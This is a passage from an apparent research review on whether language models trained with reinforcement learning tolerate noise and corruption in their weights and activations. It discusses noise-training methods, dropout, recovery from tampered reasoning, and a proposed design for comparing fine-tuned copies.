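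The tolerance doesn't extend to every kind of damage. SPrPO also helped with dropout, weights rounded to six bits and the removal of the least important channels. But with weights rounded to four bits, SPrPO scored 48.1% on ALFWorld, about the same as ordinary training (47.8%) and well below SAM (59.6%). In one case, training with equal Gaussian noise made the model less tolerant. With a fifth of the channels removed, its success rate on ALFWorld was 23.7%, compared with 41.7% after training without noise.

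All of these tests damage weights or MLP channels. None replaces a hidden state with zeros or with a vector from another input, so SPrPO's gains may not apply to the corruptions in the chess study.

### Noise that serves another purpose

Researchers often add noise in training without trying to make the finished model tolerate it. The classic example is dropout, which Srivastava and colleagues presented in 2014 as a way to prevent overfitting, which is when a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples instead of the general pattern. Dropout randomly removes some of the network's internal numbers during training, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. This could also make it somewhat tolerant of missing numbers. But dropout isn't a safe addition to reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues tried it during training, their agents collapsed.

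Newer methods serve other purposes. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (2026) disturbs hidden states during reinforcement learning to keep training stable. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) uses dropout to make the sampled answers more varied, because GRPO needs variation among answers to learn. With dropout, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 27.29% to 29.01%.

A gain of 1.7 points on ordinary maths problems is at best evidence about exploration. To test whether the model also tolerates corruption better, researchers would have to corrupt its vectors after training and compare it with a model trained without dropout. Stable training isn't evidence of tolerance either, because a run can go smoothly and still produce a model that fails as soon as its activations change.

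### Recovering from bad text

Reasoning models can often recover from mistakes in their own written reasoning. When researchers tampered with this reasoning partway through in 2026, the models usually still reached the right answer, but they wrote much more to get there. Many reasoning models have been trained with reinforcement learning, which might explain this robustness.

Experiments by Shahani and Scheutz show why corrupted text and corrupted vectors need separate tests. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and gave it 15 problems from AIME 2025, a difficult maths competition. When they put partly incorrect working before a problem, the model corrected about 83% of the visible errors, whether its activations were intact or had weak noise added.

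In the main test, which had no planted errors, they added noise to the activations at every layer.

| Noise strength σ | Correct answers out of 15 | Arithmetic errors | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.004 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.006 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 0.007 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 10.4 |
| 0.008 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 11.8 |

Shahani and Scheutz describe the model's reasoning as largely intact, because it usually still set up the right equations and took the steps in a sensible order. By that standard the structure survived. But at σ = 0.008 the model solved only a fifth as many problems as before. (The numbers are small, since even the undisturbed model left ten of the 15 unfinished.)

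A model can read a wrong sentence, compute ordinary vectors from it, compare them with the question, and write a correction that later tokens can attend to. This process probably explains the extra length of the reasoning. Noise in the activations leaves no such sentence to correct, and it also affects the steps needed to make a correction. McKenzie and colleagues' steered model likewise restarted less often than an unsteered copy.

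The 83% figure also suggests that a model can learn to correct written mistakes by imitation, at least when it imitates a model trained with reinforcement learning. So recovery doesn't show that the reward itself is necessary, even for correcting mistakes in text.

### A fair comparison

The chess study lacks a comparison between copies of one checkpoint trained further with SFT and copies trained further with reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. That comparison would also answer the general question. If both groups become more tolerant of corruption than the original, the cause is probably extra training in general. If only the reinforcement learning group does, the reward or the practice of learning from sampled answers is a likelier explanation. Adding noise during reinforcement learning in a third group would show how tolerant models can become when training is designed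 for it.

Even with equal training steps, the GRPO copies may process far more text than the SFT copies, because GRPO samples several answers per question. Researchers could record how many tokens the GRPO copies process and train a second SFT group on the same number.

Each group needs several training runs. On WebShop, the standard deviation across Wang and colleagues' three ordinary runs was 4.4 points with intact weights and 9.2 points with weights rounded to six bits. Corruption can therefore increase chance differences between runs, and comparing only one run per group could easily give the wrong result.

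All copies should then receive the same corruptions in the same places, including exact zeros, averages, swaps, and random vectors at half, one and two times the length of the vector they replace. These lengths are best measured separately in each copy, because training may change them. Adding fixed-size noise would also help, since a copy that tolerates it but not noise scaled to its own vectors has probably just learned to produce longer vectors.

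The copies will also differ in undisturbed accuracy, which makes it hard to choose between absolute losses and retention ratios. One solution is to save checkpoints throughout training and compare an SFT copy with a reinforcement learning copy that has the same undisturbed score. Both measures then rank the two copies' tolerance in the same order.
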